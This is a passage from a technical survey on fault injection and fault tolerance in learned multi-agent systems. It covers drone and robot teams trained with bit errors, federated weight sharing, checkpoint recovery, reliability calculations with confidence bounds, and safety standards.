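Permanent faults were harder to repair, but the agent could sometimes adapt to them. If a stuck bit corrupted the value of a square on its usual route, the agent learned to go another way. Like a broken teammate, a permanent fault stays the same long enough for the agent to learn about it. But above a certain error rate, 1,000 extra episodes brought no clear improvement. Wan and colleagues attribute this to the agent taking few random actions late in training, which gives it little chance to find an alternative.

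In the neural network, bits stuck at 0 had a negligible effect up to an error rate of 0.7%, while bits stuck at 1 noticeably harmed training at 0.2%. The network's weights contained about seven times as many 0 bits as 1 bits, so a bit stuck at 0 usually had the right value already.

Updates cannot repair every kind of corrupted value. Slooff, Etim and colleagues (2026) found in *Fault Injection Attacks on Q-Learning* that infinite values persist in a table of Q-values, because the average of infinity and any finite number is still infinite.

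### Learners that share their weights

In *federated* reinforcement learning, several agents learn separately and regularly combine their policies. Wan, Anwar and colleagues (2022), in *FRL-FI*, tested this with 12 agents, each in its own maze. After every episode, each agent sends its weights to a server. If θᵢ stands for agent *i*'s weights and *n* for the number of agents, the server sends back

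θᵢ′ = αθᵢ + [(1 − α)/(*n* − 1)] Σⱼ≠ᵢ θⱼ

As training goes on, α approaches 1/*n*, so every agent ends up with the plain average. These agents cooperate only in learning. Each has its own task and reward, so the failure of one does not leave the others with more work.

Faults in the server did more harm than faults in an agent because they reach every agent at full size. Under the formula, once α has reached 1/12, an error of 12 in one agent's weight becomes an error of 1 in all 12 agents. If the same error arises in the weights that the server sends out, every agent receives an error of 12.

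Averaging spreads an agent's error without removing it, because the mean over all agents stays the same. Further learning has to remove the error. An agent that sends a bad update in every round adds a new error each time. *Byzantine-resilient UAV swarm federated reinforcement learning for low-altitude economy* addresses this threat and proposes a different way of combining updates when an attacker controls some of the drones.

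Timing had the same effect as for a single learner. Low error rates early in training did no harm, while higher rates later on lowered the success rate. After errors in episode 900, the shared policy still recovered to a success rate above 96% if training continued long enough.

Wan and colleagues also introduced errors into policies that had finished training. An error in a single action did little harm because the agent could correct its course over the next few actions, but an error in a stored weight affected every later action. To limit the damage, they recorded the range of each layer's weights after training and skipped any weight that later fell more than 10% outside it. This raised the success rate 3.3-fold, so the unprotected agents can have succeeded at most about 30% of the time. Only the agents that were still learning could recover without such a safeguard, though the error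 rates in the recovery test may have differed from those used here.

Tests of language-model agents can use the same design. *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (2026) flips two bits in one randomly chosen weight and leaves the error in place for the whole task, so the model reuses the corrupted weight at every step.

The 12 agents' shared policy withstood faults better than the policy of an agent that learned alone. But the lone agent had trained in only one maze, and Wan and colleagues attribute the difference largely to the variety of mazes used to train the shared policy. Training a single agent in all 12 mazes would show whether sharing weights itself adds any protection.

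In a second task, four simulated drones had to fly as far as possible without colliding. Server faults and late faults again did the most harm. Less frequent contact with the server made agent faults more damaging, because a faulty drone received correct weights less often, but it made server faults less damaging, because the server had fewer opportunities to pass them on.

### Detecting a damaged learner

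To speed up recovery, the server in Wan and colleagues' system saves a copy of its weights every five rounds of communication. In the maze task, if an agent's reward falls by more than 25% for 50 episodes in a row, the server treats it as a fault. If only one agent is affected, that agent receives the saved weights. If more than half are affected, the server reverts to its saved copy. With this protection, the success rate stayed above 96%.

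The rule would not work in a team with one shared reward, because a fault in any member would lower every member's reward and look like a server fault. It also cannot distinguish a corrupted weight from a broken motor. Restoring the saved weights after a motor failure would erase whatever the team had begun to learn about coping with it.

Some faults do not show up in the reward. *Detecting Silent Faults at the Environment-Trainer Boundary in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies errors in the data that pass from the simulator to the learning program. In 888 of 900 runs, the final weights differed from those of a fault-free run with the same random seed, but checks of the learning curve did not reveal the faults' effects. Such errors also occur in multi-agent software, where the records are more complicated because agents take turns or leave early.

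### Training with deliberate bit errors

A designer may accept bit errors in order to save energy. Lowering a processor's voltage reduces its energy use with the square of the voltage, but makes some memory bits unreliable. At a given voltage the same bits fail every time, in different places on each chip. Wan, Chandramoorthy and colleagues (2023), in *BERRY*, trained drone policies to tolerate these errors. Their method extends Q-learning with a neural network, and each update has two passes:

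1. Draw a batch of past steps from memory.
2. In the *clean pass*, calculate how the weights should change to reduce the network's error on this batch.
3. Copy the network, together with the second network that supplies its learning targets, and flip bits in both copies at a chosen rate.
4. In the *perturbed pass*, repeat the calculation with the corrupted copies.
5. Apply both changes to the original, uncorrupted weights.

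The clean pass preserves performance when no bits are flipped, and the perturbed pass favours weights that still work when some of their bits are wrong. Because the flips occur only in copies of the weights, they don't accumulate or damage what the network has learned. They are part of the training task, like a teammate that crashes in some episodes.

The table shows the percentage of successful flights for a single simulated drone, averaged over 500 patterns of bit errors.

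| Bit error rate in the test | Ordinary training | BERRY |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.4 | 88.8 |
| 0.01% | 84.0 | 88.6 |
| 0.1% | 69.2 | 84.4 |
| 0.5% | 48.6 | 79.2 |
| 1% | 33.0 | 74.8 |

At an error rate of 1%, the ordinary policy lost 55.4 points and the adaptation gain from BERRY was 41.8, so at least three quarters of the loss was avoidable. When there were no errors, BERRY showed no measurable loss in performance compared with ordinary training. These figures are averages, so they do not show how much results vary between chips or training runs.

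The protection also carried over to error patterns measured on two real chips. A policy trained at an error rate of 0.5% succeeded in 77.2% of flights on one chip at an error rate of 0.74%. On the other chip, where the errors lined up in columns, it succeeded in 81.8% of flights at an error rate of 0.32%.

A drone can also continue training on its own low-voltage chip. The errors then corrupt the learner's real weights, but always in the same places, so the learner can adapt to them. At 70% of the lowest error-free voltage, a drone trained only in advance succeeded in 63.8% of flights, and 6,000 more training steps on its own chip raised this to 84.8%. At 77% of that voltage, the same extra training made almost no difference (85.0% against 84.4%), so the large gain at the lower voltage probably came from learning the chip's particular errors and not just from longer training.

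### Several drones with bit errors

*MulBERRY* (Wan, Chandramoorthy and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to groups of 4 to 12 drones that share a policy through a server. When all the drones learned at low voltage at once, the shared policy did not converge. It did converge when they alternated between low voltage and normal, error-free operation. Later updates therefore seem to repair the policy only if some learners are working correctly.

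A follow-up, *FortiSky* (Wan, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026), tested groups of four drones under random errors and under errors chosen by an attacker who knows the policy. At the lowest voltage, drones trained without errors succeeded in 24.2% of flights, and those trained with low-voltage errors succeeded in 88.6%. When an attacker could flip up to 60 bits in each drone's policy, the success rate was 15.2% after ordinary training and 90.0% after training with attacker-chosen flips.

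Which bits are wrong can matter far more than how many. Sixty well-chosen bit flips did much more harm than running at 74% of the error-free voltage, where the error rate published with BERRY implies about 18,000 wrong bits in a policy of this size. Drones trained without errors still succeeded in 67.6% of flights at that voltage.

In Wan and colleagues' experiments, training with random errors helped against chosen flips much more than the reverse, although they conclude that training on either kind of error gives little protection against the other. Training with random errors raised the success rate against 60 chosen flips from 15.2% to over 60%, while training with chosen flips raised the success rate at the lowest voltage only from 24.2% to 31.3%. In the motorway study described earlier, by contrast, training with random false readings gave almost no protection against chosen ones.

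In FortiSky's formal model, as in the maze experiment, each drone acts in its own environment, so these results do not show whether healthy agents can compensate for a partner with a corrupted policy. In a team with a shared task, the healthy agents would observe only the partner's strange behavior, and could learn to adapt to it as they would to any other misbehaving teammate.

### Protecting the training run

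Engineers also try to keep faults away from the learner. *Belayer* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) does this for language models that learn to act as agents. During training, such a model runs commands and edits files inside a *container*, an isolated software environment, and one attempt at a task can take many steps. Injecting faults with a probability of 0.5% affected about 9% of attempts and visibly changed the model's validation results.

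Some failures also mislead the model. In one case, an injected fault made the container run out of memory, and the model received the error message as an ordinary observation. The model treated the error as part of the programming problem and changed its next action, so it never got to the actual bug.

Belayer saves the container's files and running processes together with the model's record of the task, usually while the model is writing its next response. If the container crashes, Belayer restores all of them to the same moment, and the model continues from there. This made recovery 1.5 to 3.5 times faster. If the program that runs the model crashes, a standby process takes over, which made recovery up to 42 times faster than a full restart. Belayer does not handle silent data corruption, such as a flipped bit that raises no error.

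This protects the training run but gives the model no practice with failures. After a successful recovery, training continues as if the crash had never happened, so in this respect the model resembles a team trained without faults. Zhou and colleagues mainly measure training time, which can't be used to predict how the finished model would react to a crash in use.

Robot training can have the same gap. In the 96-robot system described in *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), when a robot's control program crashes, the unfinished episode is deleted and training continues with the episodes already stored. If crashes are more common in certain situations, the policy will be trained on less data from them. Designers who expect such failures in use would have to inject them deliberately and keep the affected episodes in the training data.

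## What do the results say about reliability in deployment?

Fault experiments only partly show how often a learned team will complete its job in deployment, because researchers choose how often faults occur in their simulators. In real use, the fault rate depends on the hardware and its surroundings.

### What each experiment estimates

Test-time fault injection estimates how a fixed policy responds to the faults the experimenter chose. If that policy is the one that will be deployed, the result is direct evidence about it, whether or not it was trained with faults.

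Injecting faults during training shows whether a team can learn to respond to them, which helps a designer decide how to train. But the returns recorded during training are poor evidence of reliability, because they come from policies that later updates replaced, and the agents were often still acting partly at random to explore. To measure the finished team's reliability, the designer has to stop the learning and inject faults again.

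A learning curve shows how performance falls and recovers after a real fault in deployment only if the team keeps learning there. But each update changes the policy slightly, so earlier fault tests gradually go out of date. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, one of the 96 robots lost the link to a motion sensor while the system was learning. It rejoined 13 minutes later after a restart, and the rest of the fleet kept working in the meantime. Because the restart fixed the problem, the incident is evidence about the training system, not about how well the policy works without that sensor.

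Assessing a product requires many tests of one team, and the drone study by Lamenza and colleagues ran many test missions. But it trained only one policy per condition, and comparing training methods requires many trained teams. The study is therefore better evidence about those policies than about training with failures.

### The reliability sum

Let P(c) be the probability that a mission takes place under fault condition c, where "no fault" is one of the conditions. Let S(π, c) be the probability that policy π succeeds under that condition. Then

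reliability = Σ_c P(c) S(π, c) + P(unlisted) S(π, unlisted)

Injection experiments estimate S for the listed faults, but the probabilities P have to come from elsewhere, such as maintenance records or trial use. The last term covers unlisted faults. These are untested, so S(π, unlisted) could be anything from 0 to 1. If 2% of missions have an unlisted fault, reliability stays uncertain by two percentage points however many tests the designer runs on the listed faults.

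Engineers have long used a similar sum for fault-tolerant computers. *Fault Injection and Dependability Evaluation of Fault-Tolerant Systems* (Arlat, Costes and colleagues, 1993) estimates *fault coverage*, the probability that a system handles a fault when one occurs. Its formula for reliability adds the probability that no fault occurs to the probability that a first fault occurs and the system handles it. The formula leaves out later faults because, on a short mission, a system is usually much more likely to mishandle the first fault than to run out of spare parts. That assumption is less safe for a team of three robots with no spares.

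Arlat and colleagues recommend drawing the injected faults, and the tasks the system is doing when they occur, at random from those expected in operation, so that the estimate is unbiased. Tests that search for the worst faults are good for finding flaws to fix, but they don't sample this way, so their failure rates do not predict failure rates in use. In one task, the best search by Gross and colleagues produced failures in 22.7% of its episodes, compared with 5% for random starting positions.

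P and S must also refer to the same event. In the chase, for example, the team may catch the target before a scheduled fault happens. If S includes such episodes, P must be the probability that a fault is scheduled. If S leaves them out, P must be the probability that a fault occurs before the mission ends.

Time limits can also make the measured coverage too low. Arlat and colleagues note that a system that has not recovered when the experiment stops might have recovered later. The 35-step limit in the chase has the same effect if real robots would have more time.

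### Which team completes more missions?

The success rates that Shi and colleagues published for the chase can illustrate the sum. Their ordinary team succeeded in 87.2% of episodes without a fault and 38.2% with one. Their fault-trained team succeeded in 84.1% and 78.9%. If a share *q* of missions has a fault, the overall success rates are

ordinary team: 0.872(1 − *q*) + 0.382*q*

fault-trained team: 0.841(1 − *q*) + 0.789*q*

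| Missions with a fault | Ordinary team succeeds | Fault-trained team succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 87.2% | 84.1% |
| 1% | 86.7% | 84.0% |
| 7.1% | 83.7% | 83.7% |
| 20% | 77.4% | 83.1% |
| 50% | 62.7% | 81.5% |

The fault-trained team completes more missions than the team trained without faults only if more than about 7% of missions have a fault. This break-even share is the fault-trained team's loss on fault-free missions divided by the sum of that loss and its gain on missions with a fault, here 3.1 / (3.1 + 40.7).

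This calculation is only illustrative, because the two teams have different networks and their figures may come from different tasks. The break-even share is also imprecise, because it depends on a difference of only 3.1 points. If each fault-free rate comes from 2,000 episodes, chance variation between episodes alone could put the break-even share from about 2% to 11%.

Both fault figures are for a robot that fails at step 5, and the ordinary team's figure is for the loss of the robot that relays messages. The break-even calculation needs an average over all likely faults. If all three robots were equally likely to fail, and the ordinary team succeeded 70% of the time after losing either of the other two, its average success rate with a fault would be 59.4% and the break-even share would rise to about 14%.

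The break-even share also refers to missions, not robots. If robots fail independently, a team of three has a fault in 7.1% of missions when each robot fails in 2.4% of them, and a team of ten does when each robot fails in only 0.7%. At a given failure rate per robot, a larger team is therefore more likely to benefit from fault training, provided that each failure does as much harm as in a small team.

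### When failures under a fault cost more

Counting missions treats all failures alike. A failure after a breakdown may be worse, for example if the team loses the broken robot as well as the target. Suppose that failing without a fault costs 1 and failing with a fault costs *k*. The fault-trained team then has the lower expected cost when

*q* / (1 − *q*) > 0.031 / (0.407*k*)

| Cost of a failure with a fault (*k*) | Break-even share of missions with a fault |
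|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13.2% |
| 1 | 7.1% |
| 5 | 1.5% |
| 10 | 0.8% |
| 100 | 0.08% |

If failures after a breakdown are ten times as bad as other failures, training with faults is worthwhile even when fewer than one mission in a hundred has a fault.

A third option is to abandon the mission as soon as a fault occurs. Suppose that this counts as a loss of 1, the same as an ordinary failure. The fault-trained team fails in 21.1% of missions with a fault, so its average loss from carrying on is 0.211*k*, and abandoning the mission is better once *k* exceeds about 4.7. If both teams abandon every mission with a fault, the ordinary team is the better choice, because it succeeds more often in missions without one. A high *k* therefore favours fault training only if the team cannot detect the fault reliably or cannot stop safely, as when drones are carrying a load together.

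### Failures without a fault

At a fault rate of 1%, the ordinary team in the example fails in 13.3% of missions, and about 95% of those failures happen with every robot working. Arlat and colleagues' formula has no term for these fault-free failures. White points out in *Designing Fault-Injection Experiments for the Reliability of Embedded Systems* that the typical reliability model assumes, often without stating it, that a system works correctly if its components are free of faults. That assumption does not suit a learned team, though it may suit a flight computer.

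To measure such failures, Gross and colleagues ran trained teams without disturbances from 25,000 random starting positions per task. Between 0% and 5.6% of episodes counted as failures under the two-standard-deviation threshold described earlier.

The share of episodes below this threshold is a poor measure of reliability because, if returns followed a bell curve, it would be 2.3% however good or bad the team was. It also does not distinguish poor coordination from a mistake by one agent.

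Collisions are more direct evidence. In a task where two agents must cover landmarks without colliding, they collided in about 16% of episodes after centralised training and in more than 20% after decentralised training. Collisions were more common in episodes that counted as failures, but they were also fairly common in the others.

In another task, one agent tells a second which landmark to go to. The second agent ended up nearest a wrong landmark in about 99% of failures, but also in about 64% of the episodes not counted as failures. The standard version of this task has three landmarks, so an agent that ignored its partner would choose wrongly about two-thirds of the time. These teams seem to have communicated very little, yet most of their episodes did not count as failures. Calculating reliability requires an absolute definition of success, such as reaching the right landmark.

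Disagreement between the agents' predicted returns might also warn of failures in deployment. In the landmark-covering task, after decentralised training, this disagreement crossed a set threshold at some point in 81.8% of failed episodes and 37.6% of the others. About 6% of episodes failed, so only about 12% of warnings would have been correct. That is too few to justify stopping a mission at every warning, but the warnings could help engineers choose which recordings to review.

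### How much can a test rule out?

A test without any failures does not show that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is *u*, the probability of seeing no failures in *n* independent tests is (1 − *u*)ⁿ. The upper bound at 95% confidence is the value of *u* that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − *u*)ⁿ = 0.05

| Tests, all successful | Failure rate still possible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
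| 4 | 53% |
| 128 | 2.3% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,000 | 0.15% |

Zhao and colleagues tested each StarCraft team on 128 episodes, which gives a bound of 2.3% with no failures and 3.7% with one. But the bound applies only to the mixture of episodes in the test. In the three-Stalker test at a 1% crash rate, only about four episodes had a crash, and a team that won all of them could still lose more than half of such episodes in the long run.

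Injecting a fault in every test episode solves this problem and greatly reduces the testing needed. Suppose 1% of missions have a certain fault, and a designer wants to show that fewer than one mission in 10,000 fails because of it. The team may then fail in at most 1% of the missions with the fault. Showing this takes 299 successful tests with the fault injected, compared with about 30,000 successful missions without injection. This approach depends on knowing how often the fault occurs, so any error in the 1% figure carries over to the result.

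Testing alone cannot show that a system meets an extreme reliability target. White considers a flight control system that must have less than a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Showing this with equally high confidence would require flying 1,000 aircraft continuously for 21,000 years. White therefore combines fault injection experiments with field data on how often parts fail and with arguments from the system's design. Design arguments are hard to make for a neural network, because nobody can tell from its weights how it will respond to a fault.

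Testing several faults also lowers confidence in the overall conclusion. If a designer has ten upper bounds, each at 95% confidence, the ten 5% risks of error can add up, so the guaranteed confidence that all ten hold is only 50%. Raising it to 95% requires 99.5% confidence in each bound, and keeping each bound at 2.3% then takes 227 successful tests per fault instead of 128.

### Faults that arrive together

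In many experiments, including those of Zhao and colleagues, agents fail independently. Real failures often have a shared cause, such as a storm, a bad batch of batteries or a faulty software update. Suppose each of three robots fails in 1% of missions. If the failures are independent, all three fail in one mission in a million. If a tenth of each robot's failures come from a shared cause that stops all three, all three fail in one mission in a thousand.

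A team that copes well with one loss may do badly after several. Lamenza and colleagues took a policy trained without failures and tested it in teams of different sizes, counting each unsuccessful mission as 500 seconds. Eight drones took 24.6 seconds on average, three took 84.5, two took 148.9 and one took 118.8, so two drones did worse than one. This weakness is hard to see in an average over all missions if few missions lose that many drones.

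A second fault can also occur while the team is still adjusting to the first. White's method tests this by injecting the second fault at a random moment within the time allowed for recovery. In the chase, for example, the experimenter could disable another robot while the team was still regrouping.

Faults can also coincide with difficult conditions. Lamenza and colleagues list bad weather among the reasons drones drop out. Strong wind also makes flying harder for the remaining drones, so a test that removes drones in calm air will overestimate S for storms. Experimenters should inject the fault and the wind together.

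### Faults that nobody listed

Li and colleagues found a weak link between tolerance of different disturbances, so a designer cannot simply average a policy's results under the tested faults to estimate how it will perform under untested ones.

The probability of an unlisted fault is easier to estimate than the team's response to it. If 299 trial missions produce no unlisted faults, such faults could still affect up to 1% of missions, by the same formula as before. When one occurs, engineers can add it to the list and test for it. The estimate holds only while conditions stay the same, because new hardware or a new site can bring new faults.

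Older industries have the same problem. Research for the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, used fault injection to estimate coverage for digital control systems in power plants, but still lists unknown failure modes among the field's significant unsolved problems.

### What safety rules require

Standards for other safety-critical systems already call for fault injection at test time. *Virtualized Fault Injection Methods in the Context of the ISO 26262 Standard* describes the standard for electronics in road vehicles, which was then about to come into force. The standard highly recommends system-level fault injection for the two most demanding of its four safety levels, because ordinary tests cannot show whether a safety measure works if normal operation never triggers it. The same is true of a learned fallback that a team uses only after a breakdown.

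The EU's AI Act is more general. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk AI systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults in the system or its environment. Developers may achieve this through redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans. This would allow a team to abandon the mission, and a team that never trained with faults could comply if it had a suitable backup. The article's separate rule for systems that keep learning in use covers biased outputs that feed back into the system's later inputs. It does not address repeating fault tests after each update.

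### From simulator to machine

Almost all the success rates in this field come from simulators, which often make failures simpler than they would be in reality. In the simulator of Lamenza and colleagues, drones can change speed and direction instantly, and a failed drone vanishes. In *Decentralized Navigation of a Cable-Towed Load using Quadrupedal Robot Team via MARL* (2025), the experimenters similarly removed one of four robots halfway through a test in which they towed a load together. The missing robot disappeared from the others' local maps, and the remaining three changed formation so that they all pulled from the front. A robot that broke down on the job might instead stay tied to the load and obstruct the others.

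In *Decentralized Aerial Manipulation of a Cable-Suspended Load using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zeng, Matoses Gimenez and colleagues (2025) trained three drones entirely in simulation to carry a 1.4-kilogram load on cables. In a test with real drones, they switched one off in flight, and it hung beneath the load and disturbed it. The other two still controlled five of the load's six degrees of freedom, turning it 180 degrees, lowering it half a metre and moving it a metre sideways.

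Zeng and colleagues describe no drone failures in training. They attribute the result partly to the fact that each drone observes the load, the target position and its own state but not its teammates, so the healthy drones received no unfamiliar readings from the failed one. A policy that observed all three drones failed the same test. The load swung so strongly that the failed drone repeatedly hit the ground, and the average position error was 1.50 metres instead of 0.67. The result was also partly due to the conventional low-level controller that steadies each drone, not just the learned policy.

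The trial shows that a team can survive such a failure, but not how often it will. Zeng and colleagues report individual flights but no success rate, and even two successes in two flights would be consistent with a failure rate of 78%. The drones also flew indoors without obstacles, while a motion-capture system measured the load's position 100 times a second. Outdoors, they would need their own cameras, which would add delays and errors.

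Judging reliability by accuracy alone can also favour a more dangerous policy. In a separate simulator with sensor noise and delays, Zeng and colleagues compared policies that controlled the drones in different ways. One that set the drones' velocities followed the target most accurately overall, but it caused hazardous oscillations, so they preferred another.

A designer can check the simulator by injecting the same fault in simulation and on hardware. Thirty hardware trials are too few to confirm a simulated failure rate of 1%, because even thirty successes would be consistent with a failure rate of 9.5%. But thirty trials can reveal a large discrepancy. If the simulator predicts one failure in 100 and the real team fails three times in 30, the simulated estimate of S is almost certainly too high.
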